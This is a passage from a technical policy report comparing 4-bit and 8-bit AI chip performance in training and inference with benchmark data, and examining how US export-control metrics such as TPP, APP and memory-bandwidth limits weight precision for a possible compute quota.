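The formula's prediction is close to one result from large machines. It predicts that a B300 training mainly in FP4 is 1.97 times as fast as a B200 training mainly in FP8, with 15% in BF16 on both. The gain in NVIDIA's MLPerf training result was 1.9-fold. The match may be partly luck, since the two systems differed in more than their number formats.

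### Measured gains from FP4

Most independent measurements show smaller gains than the formula predicts. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) timed several ways of training an 8-billion-weight Llama 3-type model on the same kind of Blackwell GPU. The loss figures come from runs of up to 160 billion tokens.

| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed relative to BF16 | Final training loss above BF16 |
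|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1 | – |
| NVIDIA's standard NVFP4 software | 27,600 | 1.47 | 1.34% |
| The same, with the last four blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | 0.87% |
| Hu's MXFP4 software | 37,200 | 1.98 | 2.11% |

For a B200 with 15% of its work in BF16, the formula gives a speed-up of 2.8 over pure BF16. NVIDIA's software achieves about half that speed-up. Before each 4-bit multiplication, the chip must find the scales, round and pack the numbers, and arrange them for the forward and backward passes. This extra work can cancel the gain from faster arithmetic. Hu combined several of these tasks into single programs, and the fastest version reached 37,900 tokens per second, twice the BF16 speed.

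Even so, Hu's MXFP4 run did useful arithmetic at only 86% of the chip's peak BF16 speed, compared with about 44% for the ordinary BF16 run. The chip's FP4 rating is at least four times its BF16 rating. Part of the doubled speed also goes to making up for lost accuracy. If each percentage point of loss gap takes 36% more tokens to close, a gap of 2.11% would use up nearly all of the speedup, though a run this short probably needs fewer extra tokens.

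Other projects have gained less. *Dory1.0-4B* used NVFP4 in every layer, including the first and last, and trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens, but ran only about 20% faster than it would have in BF16. In attention, 4-bit arithmetic can even slow training down. *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents attention software for Blackwell chips, found that its fully 4-bit version was slower than versions that keep most numbers in 8 bits and had a slightly higher loss. The 4-bit version needs six separately rounded copies of the data, and making them takes more of the backward pass than any other task.

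## Which precisions matter for running models?

Many open models released since 2025 have 4-bit weights, but most of them multiply in 8 or 16 bits as released, so a chip runs them at its FP8 or BF16 rating. The 4-bit weights still help while a model generates its answer, because the chip usually spends more time fetching numbers than multiplying them, and 4-bit weights take half as long to fetch as 8-bit ones. A chip's FP4 rating matters most when the chip is processing long prompts or serving many users at once.

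### Prefill and decode on one chip

In prefill, the chip uses each fetched weight for every token of the prompt. In decode, it fetches the weights again for each new token, along with the KV cache, which holds the attention layers' results for every earlier token.

One H200 has an FP8 rating of 1,979 TFLOP/s, the same as the H100's, and 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Running a model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token takes 70 billion MACs, or 140 billion FLOP, per token.

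For an 8,000-token prompt, the arithmetic of prefill (processing the prompt) takes at least 0.57 seconds in FP8, while fetching 70 GB of weights takes 0.015 seconds. Arithmetic therefore limits the speed of prefill, and a chip that runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8 could halve the time.

In decode for one user, fetching the weights takes 14.6 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes 0.07 milliseconds, so the chip can generate at most 69 tokens a second. If the operator stores the weights in 4 bits, the chip fetches 35 GB in 7.3 milliseconds, expands each weight to FP8 and multiplies as before. This doubles the limit to 137 tokens a second without any FP4 arithmetic. In NVFP4, the added scaling factors bring the weights to 39.4 GB, which lowers the limit to 122 tokens a second.

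Users served together share each fetch but need separate arithmetic, so adding users increases arithmetic time relative to fetch time. The table gives the minimum time in milliseconds for one decode step, in which every user gets one token. The last column is hypothetical, since the H200 has no FP4 units.

| Users | FP8 weights, FP8 arithmetic | NVFP4 weights, FP8 arithmetic | NVFP4 weights, FP4 arithmetic at twice the speed |
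|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 14.6 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 14.6 | 14.1 | 8.2 |
| 400 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 14.1 |

Up to about 116 users, only the storage format matters. At 400 users, only the arithmetic does.

The table leaves out the KV cache, and fetching that cache keeps many real services from reaching the bottom rows. Llama 3 70B, a model of this size, caches 163,840 numbers per token of conversation. Once a conversation passes about 2,000 tokens, fetching its cache in FP8 takes longer than doing its arithmetic. Adding users with conversations longer than this never makes arithmetic the bottleneck. Newer models have smaller caches, which raises the threshold. IFP notes that DeepSeek's compressed attention freed up bandwidth in this way, but that its later sparse attention cut the arithmetic as well.

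Operators can also use idle arithmetic capacity to fetch the weights less often per token. In speculative decoding, a small predictor drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, so one fetch of the weights can produce several tokens. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) tested this on DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. Using the model's built-in predictor cut the cost from $0.251 to $0.057 per million tokens. The gain is smaller with large batches, which leave less arithmetic capacity idle.

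Actual decode speeds are often far below the bandwidth limit. One of SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* estimates that GLM-5, another mixture-of-experts model, fetches about 42 GB per token in MXFP8 and 21 GB in NVFP4. Eight B200s, with 64 TB/s of combined memory bandwidth, could therefore reach about 1,500 tokens a second for one user in MXFP8 or 3,000 in NVFP4. The best conventional software reached only 256, using FP4, because GPUs lose time starting and synchronising many small programs. TileRT, which merges them into one continuous program, reached 494 in FP8, so at these speeds better software gained more than a shorter format.

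Because the two stages need different hardware, large services often run them on separate chips. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) describes the Rubin CPX, a chip with cheaper and slower memory that NVIDIA planned for prefill alone. But arithmetic does not dominate the processing of every long prompt. In a SemiAnalysis test built from recorded sessions of coding agents, the median prompt has 140,000 tokens. Up to 99.2% of them can come from the cache of earlier turns, which would leave only about 1,100 to process.

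### Storing in 4 bits and calculating in 4 bits

Every multiplication has two inputs, a weight and an activation, which is a number that the model computes from the user's text. A chip uses its FP4 units only if both inputs are in FP4. If the activation has 8 bits, the chip expands the weight and uses its FP8 units, so the 4-bit format saves only memory and bandwidth.

The open models of 2025 and 2026 include both kinds. The table covers their expert layers, which hold most of the weights.

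| Model | Weights | Activations | Rating that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (2025) | MXFP4 | 16-bit | BF16 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking (2025) | INT4 | 16-bit | BF16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), on an H100 or H200 | FP4 | 8-bit or longer | FP8 or BF16 |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (2026) | MXFP4 | MXFP8 | FP8 |
| NVIDIA's version of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | NVFP4 | NVFP4 | FP4 |
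| AMD's version of Kimi K3 (2026) | MXFP4 | MXFP4 | FP4 |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists two formats for the model. NVIDIA lists the H100 and H200, which have no FP4 units, as test hardware for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Chipmakers produce the versions that calculate in 4 bits. NVIDIA converts only the expert layers to 4 bits, and AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* leaves attention in FP8, so more than one of a chip's FLOP ratings applies even to these versions.

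There is less evidence about closed models. In December 2025, IFP wrote that frontier companies used FP8 more often than FP4, even on Blackwell chips. Two months later, Patel and colleagues wrote that the top labs all served models in FP4. Neither broke this down by company, and "using FP4" could mean storing weights in 4 bits or calculating in 4 bits.

A chip can now store weights in fewer bits than any format it multiplies in. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) describes a Rubin mode that stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values shared by 512 weights. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1,094 GB this way, compared with 1,488 GB in MXFP4. But the GPU still multiplies in FP8, so its peak with 3-bit weights is 17.5 PFLOP/s, half its dense FP4 rating.

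### How much accuracy 4-bit formats lose

In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in accuracy of a reasoning model with 14 billion weights on 120 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition. They converted the model directly, then retrained it with 4-bit rounding switched on. They also gave the BF16 model extra training to make the comparison fair. The table shows the best score for each format.

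| Format | Converted directly | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 56.8% | 65.5% |
| MXFP4 weights, 16-bit activations | 50.4% | 68.0% |
| MXFP4 weights and activations | 44.0% | 65.9% |
| NVFP4 weights, activations and cache | 50.1% | 65.9% |

Direct conversion lowered scores by 6 to 13 points, and retraining recovered the full loss. Retraining recovered less on a model with 8 billion weights, which scored 41.9% with everything in NVFP4, against 48.8% for the BF16 version after the same amount of training.

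Most of the damage came from tokens that the model was nearly certain about, such as digits and operators. Rounding rarely changed which token was most likely, but it gave the alternatives a little more probability, so the model occasionally picked a wrong digit and carried the error through the rest of the solution. Letting the BF16 model choose only these near-certain tokens recovered much of the lost accuracy. Easy tests can hide the problem. After direct conversion, the smaller model lost 2 points on GSM8K's school problems but 13.5 on AIME.

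NVIDIA, which sells FP4 hardware, reports smaller losses for much larger models. NVIDIA (2026) compared its NVFP4 version of Kimi K3 with the original on six benchmarks, and no score fell by more than 0.8 points. But the original already had 4-bit expert weights, so the test covers only the further changes, such as storing attention weights in fewer bits. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA reports 89.49% in FP8 and 89.33% in NVFP4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A separate FP8 reference score was 89.00%, so the format mattered less than the variation between test runs.

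### Can an H200 do without FP4 units?

IFP argues that an H200 gets much of the benefit of 4-bit models by storing weights in FP4 and calculating in FP8. The calculation for the 70-billion-weight model supports this for decode with up to about a hundred users. Kimi K3's combination of MXFP4 and MXFP8 suits a chip like the H200 by design.

Comparisons between chips with equal ratings also show how much memory matters. InferenceX is a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs on NVIDIA and AMD chips, with tuning help from both companies. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Chip Comparison* reports that an H100 running DeepSeek R1 in FP8 produced 154 tokens a second when each user received 97. Elsewhere, SemiAnalysis reports that an H200 produced 746 when each user received 99. The H200 differs only in its memory, which has 43% more bandwidth and more room for weights and caches.

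Extra FP4 speed, by contrast, has so far brought little gain in practice. The B300's FP4 rating is 1.5 times the B200's, with the same bandwidth, but Patel and colleagues measured only a 1.1-fold gain in FP4. They suspect the cause is immature software, which may also explain why they measured a gain of up to 1.5-fold in FP8, even though the two chips' FP8 ratings are equal.

Lee and colleagues' speed tests point the other way. On a B200, the all-NVFP4 model produced up to 3.1 times as many tokens as the BF16 model. Much of this gain came from its smaller cache, which let more users share the chip. When answers were short enough for both versions to serve equally large batches, the NVFP4 model produced 1.8 to 1.9 times as many tokens, a gain the researchers attribute mainly to 4-bit arithmetic. But they did not test 4-bit weights with FP8 arithmetic, the combination an H200 would use, so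 it is unclear how much of the gain requires FP4 units.

IFP's argument is weakest for prefill. A B200's FP4 rating is twice its FP8 rating, so a model that does all its arithmetic in 4 bits could read prompts up to twice as fast as in FP8. IFP acknowledges that some companies are trying to achieve this speedup.

An eight-chip H200 server also has too little memory for some very large models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,488 GB in MXFP4, and the server has roughly 1,130 GB. SemiAnalysis notes that NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, "struggles to serve K3 at all".

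### The thirtyfold claim

NVIDIA has marketed the GB200 as 30 times as fast as the H200 at running models. IFP divides this figure by three factors:

30 / (2 × 3.5 × 2.5) ≈ 1.7

The factor of 2 accounts for format, because NVIDIA compared FP4 on the GB200 with FP8 on the H200. The factor of 3.5 accounts for networking. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many chips, which exchange data in every layer. NVIDIA's fast NVLink connections join 72 GB200s but only 8 H200s, and IFP read the resulting slowdowns off NVIDIA's chart. Speed fell from 24 to 17 tokens a second beyond 8 chips, from 11.5 to 8.5 beyond 16, and from 5.5 to 3 beyond 32. Together, these drops leave 29% of the original performance, a 3.5-fold loss. The factor of 2.5 accounts for price, since a buyer could spend the difference on more H200s.

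The networking factor is the most open to dispute. IFP removes it because NVIDIA once advertised Hopper systems with 256 chips on NVLink, but those systems no longer appear to be on sale. If buyers cannot connect more than eight H200s over NVLink, IFP estimates that Blackwell has an advantage of 2.5 to 5 times per dollar on typical large mixture-of-experts models. For slow services, where NVIDIA's claimed gain falls to fivefold, IFP finds no advantage per dollar.

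InferenceX results from SemiAnalysis allow a check with the number format held constant. The results used here are for DeepSeek R1 in FP8, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

| Comparison with H200 | Tokens per second per user | Speed per chip | Tokens per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200, eight-chip servers | 50 | 3.05× | 2.15× |
| B200, eight-chip servers | 89 | 1.78× | 1.26× |
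| B200, eight-chip servers | 128 | 1.68× | 1.19× |
| GB200, 72-chip rack | 99 | 6.38× | 4.19× |
| GB200, 72-chip rack | 133 | 5.00× | 3.28× |

For eight-chip servers, the gain per dollar is sometimes above and sometimes below IFP's 1.7. The rack's gain is two to two and a half times as large as the servers' and falls within IFP's range of 2.5 to 5, so the 1.7 describes a Blackwell server better than the rack that NVIDIA's claim was about. At 128 tokens a second, the B200's lead nearly equals its 1.67-fold advantage in memory bandwidth and is well below its 2.3-fold advantage in FP8 rating.

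The individual factors are less well supported than the total. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* isolates networking by running the same model in FP4 on both systems. The GB200 rack's advantage per chip was 1.15-fold at 25 tokens a second per user, peaked at 4.39-fold at 125, and had disappeared by 250. No single networking factor fits that range. The price factor looks too high. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* lists July 2026 costs of $1.73 an hour for a B200 and $1.22 for an H200, a ratio of 1.4. Ibarra and colleagues give $1.84 for a GB200, for a ratio of 1.5. With a price factor of 1.5 instead of 2.5, IFP's calculation leaves 2.9.

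Patel and colleagues conclude instead that NVIDIA "under promised". They measured up to 98 times as many tokens per GB200 as per H100, and 9.7 to 65 times as many per dollar. But they compared FP4 on the GB200 with FP8 on the H100, which in the tests above produced about a fifth as many tokens as the H200. The GB300's peak gain over the H100 was 100-fold in FP4 and 65-fold in FP8. This suggests that switching from FP8 to FP4 raises output about 1.5-fold, half the ratio between the chip's FP4 and FP8 ratings, although the two peaks may come from different serving speeds.

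Newer models may favour Blackwell more. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports NVIDIA's claim that the GB300 delivers 20 times the H200's performance per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis has no H200 results for that model at the speeds it tested, so independent comparisons still rely on DeepSeek R1.

Claims for Rubin also depend on the baseline. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that a pre-production Rubin rack produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack, but it used GB200 results from 2025, and its own results were not independently checked. Against a GB300 rack with July 2026 software, Ibarra and colleagues put Rubin's lead at about twofold at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about fourfold near 200.

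### Training that mostly generates text

Reinforcement learning, which developers use after pretraining to teach models to reason, includes a large amount of inference. The model writes answers to a set of problems, software scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model has to write new answers at every step because each update changes it. Gholipour and Assuncao (2026) point out in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* that the answer-writing stage runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers.

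Generation takes a larger share of training time as answers get longer. In tests on a model with only 1.5 billion weights, it took at least 50% in *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) and 65% on average in *SRT* (2026). *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70% when answers can run to 16,000 tokens, and identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit.

*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) breaks down the computing used in a complete training project. In a short first stage, generation took 37% of each step for a model with 8 billion weights and 23% for one with 30 billion. In the long second stage, it took 81% and 87%. The second stage used 1,697 GPU-hours, compared with 327 for all the other training combined. These figures exclude the original pretraining because the team started from existing models.

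These shares of time are very different from the shares of arithmetic. A training pass takes three times as much arithmetic as generating the same text, so generation accounts for only about a quarter of the operations if the model trains once on each answer. In the second stage, the 8-billion-weight model spent 373 of every 462 seconds generating, so its chips did arithmetic less than a twelfth as fast during generation as during the rest of the step. Part of the gap arose because a few very long answers held up each batch.

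Frontier companies do not publish their shares, and their software may waste less time. But a chip bought for "training" may spend much of its working hours on decode, where 4-bit weights help more than a higher FP4 rating. Companies that pretrain in FP4 would still use the higher rating during pretraining.

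## How have governments and researchers weighted precision so far?

Since 1991, export regulators have rated computers and chips with three formulas that weight low-precision operations differently. Composite Theoretical Performance, the 1991 formula, gave a 4-bit operation more than a third of the weight of a 64-bit one. Adjusted Peak Performance, which replaced it in 2006, gives a 4-bit operation no weight. Total processing performance (TPP), the US measure for AI chips, gives it one sixteenth. A Rubin GPU therefore counts as about 16 H100s under the 1991 formula, between one and three under the 2006 formula, and about nine under TPP.

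### Composite Theoretical Performance, 1991–2006

Governments controlled computer exports long before AI chips existed, and they needed a number to decide which machines required a licence. In the US, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls. *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance*, which BIS published in 2006, calls for a rating that is easy to calculate, independent of software and open to government audit, and that gives a single number per computer.

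From August 1991 to April 2006, BIS used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. CTP counted operations on numbers of any length and multiplied each rate by a word-length factor, usually given as:

factor = 1/3 + bits / 96

The factor is 1 at 64 bits and never falls below a third. Such a floor suits a processor that handles one number at a time, because a short number occupies the arithmetic unit for as long as a long one. The table compares the factor with the weights in the two later formulas, all scaled so that a 64-bit operation counts as 1.

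| Bits per number | CTP | Adjusted Peak Performance | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The CTP factor inflates the scores of AI chips, because they process more numbers per clock cycle when the numbers are shorter. A chip that is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 scores 1.67 times as high at 8 bits. If its speed doubles again at 4 bits, its score rises another 1.8-fold. With these weights, the H100's best score is 1,979 × 0.42 ≈ 825, in FP8, and Rubin's is 35,000 × 0.375 = 13,125, in FP4. One Rubin therefore counts as about 16 H100s, although it is only four times as fast on 16-bit numbers.

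According to the 2006 guide, BIS abandoned CTP because the formula no longer ranked computers correctly and had become hard to calculate, not because of how it treated short numbers. CTP overrated machines built from ordinary mass-market processors compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers and were then the leading machines for scientific work. Some ratings required confidential details of a computer's design, and even with those details experts could not always agree on the value. In 2005, the United States and Japan proposed a replacement, and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among some 40 countries, accepted it unanimously.

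### Adjusted Peak Performance

Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the clock speed by the number of such operations per cycle, which gives a rate R. The exporter then multiplies R by a weight W and adds up the processors:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

APP's weighting factor, W, is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, and the result is expressed in weighted teraFLOPS (WT). BIS based the 0.9 on the share of peak speed that vector machines reached on the applications it cared about, so the weighting is meant to correct for the gap between peak and sustained speed. CTP and TPP have no such correction.

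Two of the guide's examples show how much the weight matters. An AMD Opteron running at 2.6 GHz with two operations per cycle has a peak of 5.2 billion operations per second and scores 0.00156 WT. A Cray X1E vector processor has a peak of 18 billion and scores 0.0163 WT. The Cray's peak is 3.5 times the Opteron's, but its score is more than ten times as high.

The guide also settled some questions that a chip quota would raise again. If a computer can run in several modes, the mode with the highest score counts. Spare processors that a programmer can't use do not count. If the manufacturer can speed up a computer later for a fee, BIS rates it at its speed when shipped and recalculates after any upgrade.

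APP is a poor measure of AI chips because a processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic scores zero, however fast it is on shorter numbers. APP is still part of US law, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) kept a limit of 70 WT for computers when it rewrote its chip rules. If GPUs get the 0.3 weight, a B300 with 1.4 TFLOP/s in FP64 scores 0.42 WT, and a rack of 72 B300s, which can do more than 1,000 PFLOP/s in FP4, scores about 30 WT, less than half the limit.

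Rubin's APP depends on which 64-bit rate counts. Its general-purpose cores reach 33 TFLOP/s, about the same as the H100's, which gives both chips 10 WT. But Rubin's tensor cores reach about 200 TFLOP/s by combining low-precision passes. The guide counts the rate at which results become visible to the programmer, which seems to include results produced this way. Rubin would then score 60 WT, compared with 20 WT for the H100's tensor cores.

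### Total processing performance

BIS introduced a different measure for AI chips in October 2022 and gave it its present form a year later. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second. Datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the advertised TOPS or TFLOP/s. If a chip supports several formats, the exporter calculates the product for each and reports the highest. For a chip that handles both dense and sparse matrices, only the dense rating counts.

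The H100 reaches 1,979 TFLOP/s in dense FP8, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its BF16 rating gives 989 × 16 = 15,824, the same apart from rounding. Rubin's FP4 and FP8 ratings both give 140,000 (35,000 × 4 and 17,500 × 8), but its FP16 rating gives only 64,000 (4,000 × 16).

| Chip | 16-bit score | 8-bit score | 4-bit score | TPP | TPP relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
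| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 | 1 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 8.8 |

Multiplying a chip's speed by the bit length cancels out the usual doubling of speed with each halving of the bits. An exporter therefore gets the same TPP from any dense row of the datasheet for the A100, H100 or B200. The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit scores use its integer formats. The choice of format matters only for chips that break the doubling pattern, and the rule always uses the format that gives the highest score. The B300's TPP is 50% higher than the B200's solely because of its FP4 speed.

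### What the TPP definition settles and leaves open

Many open models multiply a 4-bit weight by an 8-bit activation. BIS defines the bit length as that of the longer input to the multiplication, so this operation counts as 8 bits. Under the same definition, NVFP4 appears to count as 4 bits because the inputs to the multiplier are 4-bit codes, even though each number takes up 4.5 bits once the shared scale factors are included. Counting 4.5 bits would raise Rubin's TPP to 157,500. The 2023 technical notes do not mention shared scales, however, so a quota that borrowed the formula would do better to specify which bit length to use.

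How to count a chip's general-purpose cores is less clear. BIS tells exporters to add up the TPP of every processing unit on the chip, but the figure usually given for the H100 includes only the tensor cores. The H100's general-purpose cores do 133.8 TFLOP/s in BF16, so counting them would add about 2,140 TPP, or 14%.

A chip's TPP can also depend on when someone measures it. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, points out that manufacturers often disable part of a chip during testing and packaging, so a finished chip can have a lower TPP than the bare silicon. At the same clock speed, all 576 tensor cores on the H100's silicon would have a TPP of about 17,270, which is 9% more than the 528 cores enabled in the SXM version. An inspector counting silicon at the factory and one counting finished chips would report different TPP totals for the same production run.

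The export rules use more than TPP to decide which chips need a licence. In 2022, BIS restricted chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 and fast connections to other chips. NVIDIA responded by selling versions with slower connections in China. In 2023, BIS dropped the connection test because it believed these versions could train AI models nearly as well. It also wanted to restrict weaker chips that buyers could combine in large numbers, but according to CSET, simply lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 would also have caught gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips.

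BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic silicon made with non-planar transistors. A data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. At a TPP of 1,600, a chip meets the density threshold if it has about 270 mm² of such silicon or less. Lighter controls apply to some chips with lower densities, including those with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800. NVIDIA's H20, made for the Chinese market, has a TPP of 2,368.

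Density helps identify advanced chips, but it doesn't measure a company's total output of computing power. If a company makes twice as many identical chips, its total TPP doubles and the density stays the same. TPP is therefore the part of the US rule that a production quota could borrow.

### Three measures in one regulation

The 2023 rule contains a third measure, which leaves out bit length and so weights every format equally. BIS uses it in a low-level control on chips that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. Precision hardly matters at that threshold, because any data-centre AI chip exceeds it in every format it is built for. As quota units, however, an unweighted count, TPP and APP would differ greatly from one another.

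| Chip | APP, general-purpose cores, 0.3 weight | TPP | Highest dense rating, unweighted (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10 | 15,832 | 1,979 |
| B300 | 0.4 | 60,000 | 15,000 |
| Rubin | 10 | 140,000 | 35,000 |
| Rubin relative to the H100 | 1× | 8.8× | 17.7× |

APP and the unweighted count suit their original purposes, neither of which requires ranking AI chips against each other. BIS wanted APP to single out supercomputers for 64-bit scientific work, and it uses the unweighted count only as a low threshold.

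### Is Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s a dense rating?

If BIS treated the 50 PFLOP/s that NVIDIA advertises for inference as a dense figure, Rubin's TPP would be 200,000 (50,000 × 4) instead of 140,000.

There is a case for doing so, because the matrices that a user gives the chip are dense and the chip creates the zeros itself. Exporters must also assume that a chip's peak is the highest value its manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, and NVIDIA claims 50.

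The case against counting Rubin's full 50 PFLOP/s is stronger. MacTOPS is a rate of multiply-accumulate computation, and Rubin's multipliers perform at most 35 PFLOP/s. BIS illustrates "dense" with the words "without sparsity", and NVIDIA describes the 50 PFLOP/s figure as sparse in a footnote. On this reading, Rubin's TPP is 140,000.

That answer still relies partly on NVIDIA's footnote. BIS defines a dense operation only by example, so another manufacturer could present a similar rating as dense because its customers supply dense matrices. Whether Rubin's rating is dense would hardly matter for export controls, since the chip exceeds every TPP threshold either way, but it would change the chip's count under a production quota by 43%. Counting only the multiply-accumulates that the multipliers actually complete would prevent the problem.

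### Adding memory bandwidth in January 2026

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would deny licences to send chips like the H200 to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. It names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is much closer to both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s.

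The bandwidth limit covers a weakness of TPP, which gives the H100 and H200 the same score although the H200 runs large models faster. Bandwidth also has no precision problem, since a byte per second is the same whatever format the bytes hold. The rule limits TPP and bandwidth separately, and a chip has to be under both limits. This works for deciding whether an exporter can apply for a licence, but a production quota that included memory would need either a second cap or a formula for trading bandwidth against arithmetic.

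Another condition limits exports of each product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. Because each chip model is compared only with its own US shipments, BIS does not have to decide how many H200s equal one MI325X. This method would not work for a cap on world production, because there is no outside total to compare it with. Exporters must also have an independent US laboratory test samples of each shipment.

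### A quota in TPP that never operated

The United States came close to running a compute quota measured in TPP. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how much AI computing power companies could send to many countries. IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, from an Indian defence think tank, reproduces part of its schedule for national validated end users, the companies that BIS would have approved to build data centres abroad. Their limits were cumulative and applied to each country:

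| Period | Cumulative limit in TPP | Limit divided by 15,825 |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The figure of 15,825 is almost exactly the TPP of one H100, so the drafters appear to have chosen round numbers of H100s and converted them to TPP. The 2027 limit of 320,000 H100s would have allowed only about 36,000 Rubins. An exemption for small buyers, 26.9 million TPP per customer per year, equals about 1,700 H100s or 192 Rubins.

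In May 2025, after protests from industry and US partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed most of the rule in November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The episode shows that a regulator can write a quota in TPP, but it provides no evidence of how well such a quota works, because no buyer or chipmaker ever had to comply with these limits.

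### A limit on rented computing power

The regulation that removed the AI Diffusion Rule also put TPP to a new use, limiting remote access to chips. Chinese companies had been able to legally rent controlled chips in other countries because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the change as narrowing that position. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

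Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or 86 Rubins. One rack of 72 Rubins has a TPP of 10.08 million, so a data centre could rent one full rack to such a customer but not two. If the rule counted only FP16 operations, a Rubin would have a TPP of 64,000 and the limit would be about 187 Rubins.

Morrison Foerster explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads over a network, as one. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social network. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The limit took effect on 19 November 2026, but the figure of 12,000,000 could still change because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

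### Epoch AI's units

Researchers who count the world's AI chips face the same conversion problem as governments. Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents (H100e) on dense 8-bit speed in its chip sales data and on 16-bit speed in its supercomputer projections. The table compares both units with the ratio of TPPs.

| Chip | H100e at 16 bits | H100e at 8 bits | TPP relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
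| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| B200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

All three units agree up to the B200. The B300 is the first chip in the table for which TPP and the 8-bit count differ, because its extra speed is only in FP4. For Rubin, the 16-bit count differs from the other two, because the chip is unusually fast in both FP8 and FP4. A forecast in 16-bit H100e and a sales total in 8-bit H100e therefore matched well when most chips were Hoppers and B200s, but they will diverge as Rubins replace those chips.

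An 8-bit count also has to specify FP8 or INT8, because one Rubin equals 8.8 H100s in FP8 and 0.13 in INT8. The choice of format also affects the estimate for the Siyuan 590, an AI chip from the Chinese company Cambricon with little public data. Epoch AI converts it using a reported INT8 rating of 512 trillion operations per second, which gives 0.26 H100e. A reported FP16 rating of 345 TFLOP/s would give 0.35.

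The chip's ratings also give inconsistent TPPs. The INT8 figure implies a TPP of at least 4,096, the FP16 figure implies 5,520, and a third report puts it at 4,493. Only the 5,520 figure is above the US licence threshold of 4,800. Epoch AI treats the public evidence on this chip as uncertain, and a quota administrator would have to demand the maker's specifications or test the chip.

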